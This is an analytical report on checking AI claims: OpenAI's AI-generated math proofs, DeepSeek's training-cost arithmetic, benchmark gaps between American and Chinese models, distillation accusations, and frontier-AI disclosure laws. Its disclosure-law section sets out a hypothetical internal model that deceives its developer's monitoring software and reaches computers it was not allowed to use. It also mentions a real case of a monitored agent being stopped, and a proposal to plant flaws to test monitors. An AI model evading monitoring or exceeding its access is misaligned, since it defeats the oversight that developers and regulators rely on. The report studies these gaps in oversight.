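Lean also cannot establish that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and formal versions of the proofs in them would also have passed a Lean check.

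### 722 manuscripts, 719 of them still standing

OpenAI published the manuscripts on GitHub on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved it would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

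The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

Only about 42% of the main results have a formalised proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that nobody has formalised.

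Mathematicians have publicly reported on only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Poor writing also slows the work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Some mathematicians may refuse to help because the Association for Human Mathematics has called on them to stop working with OpenAI.

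No journal appears to have accepted the Navier–Stokes paper or any of the 722 manuscripts by late November. This is weak evidence against them, since experts often take months or years to review a major result.

OpenAI has not always released its proofs. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Outsiders cannot verify the claim without the proof.

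### From a theorem to a capability

If OpenAI has described its process honestly, a valid proof shows only that the process worked at least once. To judge the model, readers also need to know how often it fails, who chose the problems, how much people helped and what the work cost. OpenAI disclosed some of this. The October figures come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

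| | Navier–Stokes proof | 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | All open Millennium problems and some others | About 4,000 |
| AI agents | About 10,000 at once | One for nearly every paper |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | Not published for each problem |
| Computing | 130 billion output tokens | Equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, on average |
| Human direction | Staff redirected agents and shared ideas between groups | Usually a single prompt |

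OpenAI's staff directed its agents' work on the Navier–Stokes proof. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. After 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff later used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others. Their role resembled managing a research team more than doing the mathematics, but their choice of where to concentrate the effort may have been decisive. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

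If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have run for about 100 years in total. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million, excluding input charges. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites an estimate by Mowshowitz of about $22 million at retail prices. The unreleased model has no public price, so both figures are rough guides to what a customer might pay.

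The October results look far cheaper, but the average of three hours seems to cover only the successes. If the model spent as long on every problem it tried, then

3 hours × 4,000 problems / 372 families ≈ 32 hours per family

That would still be very cheap for original research. The same figures suggest a success rate of 372 / 4,000, or about 9%, but this is also a rough estimate, because a family may answer more than one problem and some of the proofs may be wrong. OpenAI also published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

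A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the problems were. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model might have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 9% success rate is a poor guide to how the model would do on problems that people choose.

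OpenAI had already taken part in a fairer test, First Proof, for which outside experts set ten research-level problems in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten, so readers can count the failures as well as the successes, although ten problems are too few for a precise success rate.

OpenAI did not publish its October prompts in full, though Mowshowitz quotes an instruction to solve each problem even if it was "open". Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat claims of solving problems with one prompt and one agent as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. The Riemann result, perhaps the most celebrated, was an exception to OpenAI's standard procedure, and people edited its paper to make it more readable.

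### Discoveries and medals without a formal proof

Most scientific claims can't be checked in Lean. On 23 September Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

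Biologists can test in a laboratory whether the enzymes work as described. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that each field has its own way of verifying claims, and that most are slower than generating ideas with AI. But even a successful experiment wouldn't show how much Claude contributed. To judge that, outsiders would need a record of what the researchers told Claude and what it added. Both accounts may be true, since Claude could have "helped" people who had already done most of the work.

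In 2025 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder reports that the model worked under the contest's time limits without internet access or other tools, and that three former medallists graded its proofs independently. OpenAI did not choose the problems, and everyone knew how many there were, so the score measures a success rate better than the October release does. But OpenAI ran the test itself and disclosed little about the model's training or costs.

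### Are claims of AI reasoning refutable?

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel argues that many announcements of AI discoveries fail a basic requirement of science. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be refutable, meaning that some possible evidence could show it to be false. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, applies this to claims that language models reason their way to new knowledge:

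1. A model can produce a correct result by reasoning or by repeating someone else's work without credit.
2. To tell which happened, outsiders would have to search the training data for the same idea, perhaps in other words or another language. Developers rarely publish that data.
3. Without a full transcript and a list of failed attempts, nobody can separate the model's contribution from the user's or judge how often it succeeds.
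4. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the experiment.

Mossel concludes that outsiders can't refute the claim that a model reasoned. He wants developers to publish the training code and data, the model, and the complete record of prompts and answers behind each discovery.

An expert could refute a Lean-checked result by showing that the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Mossel is criticizing the further claim that the model reached the results by reasoning, which Lean can't check. But he overstates how much access a critic needs. Bloom refuted the claim about the Erdős problems without seeing GPT-5's training data, because one earlier paper is enough to show that a solution isn't new. Mossel also cites a 2023 claim that an AI system had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Without searching the training data,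 experts later showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

Outsiders can't prove that no earlier source exists in the training data, but Popper required only that a claim be open to refutation. The data is very unlikely to have contained an unnoticed complete proof for Navier–Stokes, because specialists had been looking for one for about 90 years.

Mossel's argument is much stronger for ideas that were never published. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been working on a related problem about the Euler equations. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped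 improve its models. Only OpenAI can search its records to check these claims, though mathematicians can compare the published proofs.

Outsiders could test whether the model can solve open problems even if they didn't have everything on Mossel's list. They would need to use the finished model, under a stated budget, on problems they chose themselves. The problems would have to be new, because OpenAI has published its solutions to the old ones.

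## Which developers hold what: DeepSeek and estimates from outside

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, and reported that training it had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time, worth $5.576 million. Developers rarely publish such specific figures for a model so close to the frontier. Outsiders can check these figures with simple arithmetic, and can use the same method to estimate the chip time and cost of training models whose developers publish much less.

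### Checking DeepSeek's arithmetic

Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For every token of training text, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the software works out how to correct it. Only active parameters count, because DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses a small part of itself for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

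6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s. These are a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. The main stage of training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged

3.29 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) = 343 trillion FLOP per second

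An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. DeepSeek therefore got about 35% of the chips' 16-bit maximum, or 17% of the 8-bit maximum. It used a mixture of the two, so the fairest figure is between them. This gives no reason for suspicion, because even at full 8-bit speed the run would have needed about 460,000 chip-hours, and DeepSeek reported almost six times as many.

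A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also shows that DeepSeek's low total of chip-hours doesn't require implausibly fast chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the Llama model's training at 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times DeepSeek's total, for comparable or worse performance. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, a little over 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, Meta's chips averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, close to DeepSeek's 343 trillion. Most of DeepSeek's saving came from a design that needs less arithmetic per token.

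The arithmetic can't prove that DeepSeek told the truth. Anyone can download the model and count its parameters, but outsiders have to take the number of tokens and chip-hours on trust. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens and chip-hours as it reported, the implied speed would be the same.

### What the $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. Its report states that the total covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The cost table has no line for salaries or for the DeepSeek R1-series reasoning model whose outputs helped train V3.

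These omissions could easily be larger than the reported cost. Running 2,048 chips for a full year provides 17.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $36 million at $2 an hour. If DeepSeek kept just this one cluster busy all year, the V3 run would account for less than a sixth of that cost. The number of chips used in one run also doesn't show how many the company owned.

Much of the argument about DeepSeek's spending compared the $5.6 million for its final training run with the hundreds of millions of dollars that leading American models cost to develop. Those development budgets include research, which DeepSeek's figure leaves out. For a like-for-like comparison, the Llama run priced at the same $2 an hour would cost about $62 million, or about 11 times as much. DeepSeek's figure is still impressive, but it is in the same range as the $7–10 million that IBM and Writer reported for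 their models.

The dispute over chips matters because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, but argues that V3 shows export controls can't completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. It also reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips. I think these points are compatible, because a company can build a good model with restricted chips and still be further behind than it would have been with better ones.

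### Estimating what others keep secret

Most developers of leading models publish neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens, so outsiders have to guess at least one number in the formula. For example, GLM-4's developer disclosed that this earlier Chinese model was trained on ten trillion tokens, but not how large it was. In its working notes, Epoch AI borrowed a speculative estimate of 200 billion parameters, which gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model had half as many active parameters, the compute estimate would halve.

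Guessing the wrong design for a model can cause a much bigger error. Someone who knew that DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters, but not that only 37 billion were active, would have overestimated its training compute 18-fold.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the training run. This avoids guessing the model's size, but companies often keep the chip count and the run's length secret too.

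Epoch AI publishes estimates for some models alongside their scores on its capabilities index (ECI). The table gives some of these estimates, from data published in May 2026.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
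| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

Epoch gives numerical error ranges for its capability scores but only one-word confidence grades for its other data, including the compute estimates. Large errors in those estimates would reverse only some comparisons between models. The estimate for GPT-5 is 3.1 times the one for GPT-4, so if it were too high by a factor of slightly more than 3.1, GPT-5 would have used less compute than GPT-4. The estimate for Grok 4 is about 120 times the one for DeepSeek-V3.2, and no ordinary mistake would reverse that order.

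Even perfect estimates of compute would be a poor guide to which model is better. Grok 4 scored less than one point above DeepSeek-V3.2 despite using vastly more compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat GPT-4 by about 20 points with a fifth of the compute, because methods improved greatly in the years between them.

Epoch's table has no training compute estimates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Meta's Muse Spark, all closed models from 2026. It also has none for earlier closed models such as Claude Opus 4. The public therefore knows least about the training compute of the models that matter most for comparing developers today.

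### Counting power instead of chips

Epoch also tracks large AI data centres by their power capacity. A big site needs electrical equipment and cooling that are hard to keep out of satellite images and planning records, even if its owner discloses nothing about the chips inside.

Estimating compute from a site's power takes a few assumptions. If a site has 100 megawatts and each chip of the H100 generation needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can run about 71,000 chips. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, those chips could perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, about nine times Epoch's estimate for training GPT-4.

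This is an estimate of what the site could do. The owner might use most of the chips to serve customers, or divide them among dozens of experiments. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives this as one reason for governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Another is that very few companies make the chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory.

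Scher and Thiergart suggest physical inspections, or chips that prove their rough location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world. The second method needs new security features, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Either method would give much better evidence than power estimates, but governments would have to agree to it.

### One Chinese model, several gaps

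Compute is only indirect evidence of a developer's capabilities, so most comparisons between American and Chinese developers use test results. They usually measure the gap as the time since a leading American model reached the same level. Published estimates range from about two to eight months.

Results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and several assessments have compared it with older American models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), published on a personal website, uses scores from Artificial Analysis.

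| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
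| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two governments' hacking results agree well, and both institutes found that the gap grew when they looked beyond short hacking tasks. UK AISI's simulated attacks require a model to work through a whole network. One has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't always tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep to a long plan.

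CAISI put GLM-5.2 about two months further behind overall than on hacking. UK AISI tested only hacking and warns that its results don't measure other abilities, so the four-month figure is not an estimate of the gap in AI generally.

### Why DeepSeek's tests and the government's disagree

The biggest disagreement was over DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own figures put it level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

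The two sets of results differ mainly because they come from different benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, which is public, V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was slightly wider on the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

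DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, but the results also fit a real weakness at certain kinds of work. V4 Pro did poorly on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond too, with an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. Because that benchmark uses public challenges, test secrecy can't fully explain the model's poor results.

Differences between models are also harder to see when both score near the maximum. On one set of competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and V4 Pro scored 97%, so the gap could not have exceeded three points however much better GPT-5.5 was. A developer that mostly reports such tests will appear close to the leader.

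CAISI sensibly chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the model on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that nothing had gone wrong. It then combined the results using a method similar to Epoch's, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Someone who cares mainly about mathematics would place V4 Pro much closer to the leading models.

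The US government has a stake in how DeepSeek's models compare with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the September 2025 announcement of an earlier evaluation, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the report makes it clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department. But its later findings did not all favour American models. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's similar results for GLM-5.2 are another reason to trust CAISI's measurements, though the two institutes work together.

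### Months and points

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the lag at four months and 8 points. These figures are much lower than CAISI's estimate of eight months, but part of the difference comes from how each organization measures the lag.

Epoch has estimated that the frontier advances 14 points a year. At that rate, closing an 8-point gap would take almost seven months, not four. The gap in points needn't match the gap in time, because new records arrive in jumps. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points, while the time since an American model had first reached 151.6 grew by only three days.

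The lag in months and the gap in points are both valid measures. The lag shows roughly how long defenders had to prepare before a given ability became freely downloadable, while the gap better describes how far ahead the leaders are now. Both have wide margins of error. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

Epoch's later figures for particular skills are closer to the governments'. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in working out furniture assembly from photographs (September 2026) and six to seven months in hacking (October). The October figure is for GLM-5.3, which is newer than the model UK AISI tested. UK AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would match the big jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The longer lag in October may mean that open models took longer to match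 that jump, though Epoch also used different tests.

The size of the gap also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. CAISI tested Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking a web browser's code, Mythos Preview scored 57%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GLM-5.2 was about 17 points behind the best Anthropic model that customers could buy, but 36 points behind one that Anthropic had not released. Chinese developers may also have better models that they haven't released, so adding the American developers' release delay to the gap between public models could overstate the American lead.

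The categories "Chinese" and "open-weight" also overlap only partly. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers its Qwen 3.6 Max only as a service. DeepSeek is not always China's leading developer. CAISI considered Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the country's most capable model in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro took its place in April, and GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* followed a month later. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still far behind the best American models.

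I estimate that in mid-2026 the best public Chinese models were four to eight months behind the best American ones for most purposes. The gap was closer to four months for short hacking tasks and closer to eight for long or unfamiliar work. Price can matter as much as the lag. UK AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 in fees with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far, but an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 70 times as many attempts with it.

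### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and DeepSeek openly described doing it with R1 and V3. The controversy is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It alleged a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, although Fortune (2026) described the allegation as one of breaking corporate law. None of the three companies appears to have published a detailed reply.

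The figures are specific, and Anthropic is well placed to see patterns across its customers' accounts. But outsiders can't inspect those accounts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Evidence that a company collected Claude's answers also doesn't show how much those answers improved its models. Comparing the models' writing styles wouldn't settle this, because a model could also have picked up Claude's style from the many Claude-written texts on the public internet.

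If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, distillation could have supplied 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text that DeepSeek used for V3. That is far too little to replace the main stage of training, but it could still matter a lot in post-training, where developers use small amounts of carefully chosen text to teach a model how to reason or use tools. DeepSeek used only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours for post-training.

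If the copying helped as much as Anthropic implies, Anthropic paid part of the cost of developing the Chinese models. The measured lag would also be a poor guide to how these companies would do without access to American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at developing exploits. This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's answers will learn least about subjects the other refuses to discuss, but the test scores can't show that this happened.

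### Developers and states that publish nothing

Each of these methods requires a downloadable model, a public service or at least a known data centre, and some developers provide none of these.

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for published scores from the 12 organisations that the Indian government supports to build AI models. (Agarwal is a government official.) They found none for nine of the 12 in the eight areas they examined, and only Sarvam AI had published results across several areas. They couldn't tell whether each of the nine had no working model, had tested one and kept the results private, or had never run the tests.

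The leading developers have gaps in their records too. Agarwal and Jain found a score of 90.6% for Sarvam's largest model on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, but none for the leading American and Chinese models they surveyed. Claude Opus 5's developer has stopped reporting MMLU because the best models all score near the top, so the missing score is not evidence that Opus 5 does badly on it. Both companies published results for Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, on which Opus 5 scored 64.7% and Sarvam's model 11.2%.

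When a developer has good reasons to publish its scores, its silence is still evidence that it lacks an excellent model. Suppose that one start-up in 20 has an excellent model, that 90% of those publish their scores, and that 30% of the rest do. Fewer than one in 100 of the start-ups that publish nothing would then have an excellent model. This reasoning applies fairly well to a company looking for investors and customers, but not to a military laboratory, which would publish nothing whether or not it had one.

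Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may refuse inspectors access to military data centres and classified research programmes. Smuggled chips are also hard to trace because they leave no formal sales records. But Barnett notes that a secret programme at the frontier would face practical limits. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Few researchers can advance the frontier, so people might notice if many of them disappeared into a government project.

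These limits are much weaker for a developer willing to be somewhat behind. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would need about 3 megawatts, so they could fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A cluster that size could therefore produce steadily better models without growing, and a search for giant data centres would probably miss it.

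## Disclosure laws and independent audits

METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic chose to let it. Laws can require disclosure from unwilling developers. The EU and California already have such laws, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Governments will learn more about the risks of frontier models as a result, but the public will still learn little about models that developers keep to themselves.

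The first American reporting rule came from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to report who held the model weights and the results of safety tests. These reports went only to the government. Because the duty to report depended on computing power, it applied whether or not a company ever released the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the duties in laws passed since then depend much more on whether a model is released.

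### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply. Signatories send the Code's most detailed document, the Model Report, to the EU's AI Office. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the report is due when a developer puts a model on the market. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with California, where developers have to publish their reports.

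California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can do this in a system card. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the originals for five years.

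SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not cover ordinary boasts about a model's skill at coding or mathematics.

New York and Illinois have largely followed California. Both also require registration-style disclosures and fees, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), but only Illinois requires audits. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the law's two starting dates.

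| Regime | Starts | What the authorities receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Model Reports, safety frameworks, serious incidents | Mainly a summary of training data |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Frameworks, reports on deployed models, anonymised incident data from 2027 |
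| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incidents within 72 hours | Frameworks, reports on deployed models |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Disclosure statements, summaries of risks from internal use, incidents within 72 hours | Frameworks, reports on deployed models, some audit results |

### Following one internal model through the rules

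Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue finishes training a model in January 2028, when all four regimes will apply. The training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. From February the company's researchers use the model to write code and run experiments, but the company offers it to nobody else. In April the model deceives the company's monitoring software and gains access to computers it wasn't allowed to use.

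California's authorities would not learn in January that a developer had finished training a model, because SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. New York's register would identify the company but not its internal models, according to Kwon and Casper, who examined New York's law as it stood in January 2026.

In February, California's SB 53 still doesn't require the company to publish a report on the model, because the law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and use by the company's own staff doesn't count. Lending the model to an outside evaluator for testing doesn't count either. The company's published framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use and how it reviews models before using them "extensively" internally. But SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", and the framework doesn't have to mention this model.

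The first official news of the model would probably come around May. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. New York also requires quarterly summaries, and Illinois requires regular ones, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York summaries don't have to include the underlying test data. Officials could therefore read that the company considers the risk low without seeing any test scores.

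The company might not have to report the April incident. In California, a model's deception of its developer counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company is the first to judge whether the incident qualifies, and if it decides that it does, it has 15 days to tell California. The deadline in New York and Illinois would be 72 hours, if their definitions also cover the case. California's other categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify under those, since it apparently injured nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage.

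The public would find out even less, because SB 53 exempts both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual report on incidents, but it must anonymise and aggregate the information. Readers of the January 2029 report might learn that an unnamed developer had reported a deceptive model. The law doesn't require even an anonymised account of the internal-use summaries.

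The EU's rules look broader. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, unless it developed and uses them solely for scientific research. But the company wouldn't owe a Model Report until it put the model on the market. Before then, the AI Office would mainly have the company's general safety framework and any report of a serious incident. A model that an American company uses only in its American offices may be outside the Act's reach altogether. If the company later sold the model in Europe, its Model Report would have to describe how it had used the model, including to develop other models, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

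Even 72 hours is a long time compared with how fast AI agents act. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Reports filed by these deadlines can help governments learn from such incidents, but they will usually arrive too late for anyone to intervene.

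Charnock and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for more specific information. They propose that developers report how their internal models score on a few public benchmarks after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers would also disclose how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Apollo Research, suggest planting flaws in AI agents' work and reporting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. The results would be harder to embellish than a description of safeguards, provided someone outside the company planted the flaws.

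### The dispute over a national rule

Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' similar laws to act as a national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three. The federal government has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). By early December, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

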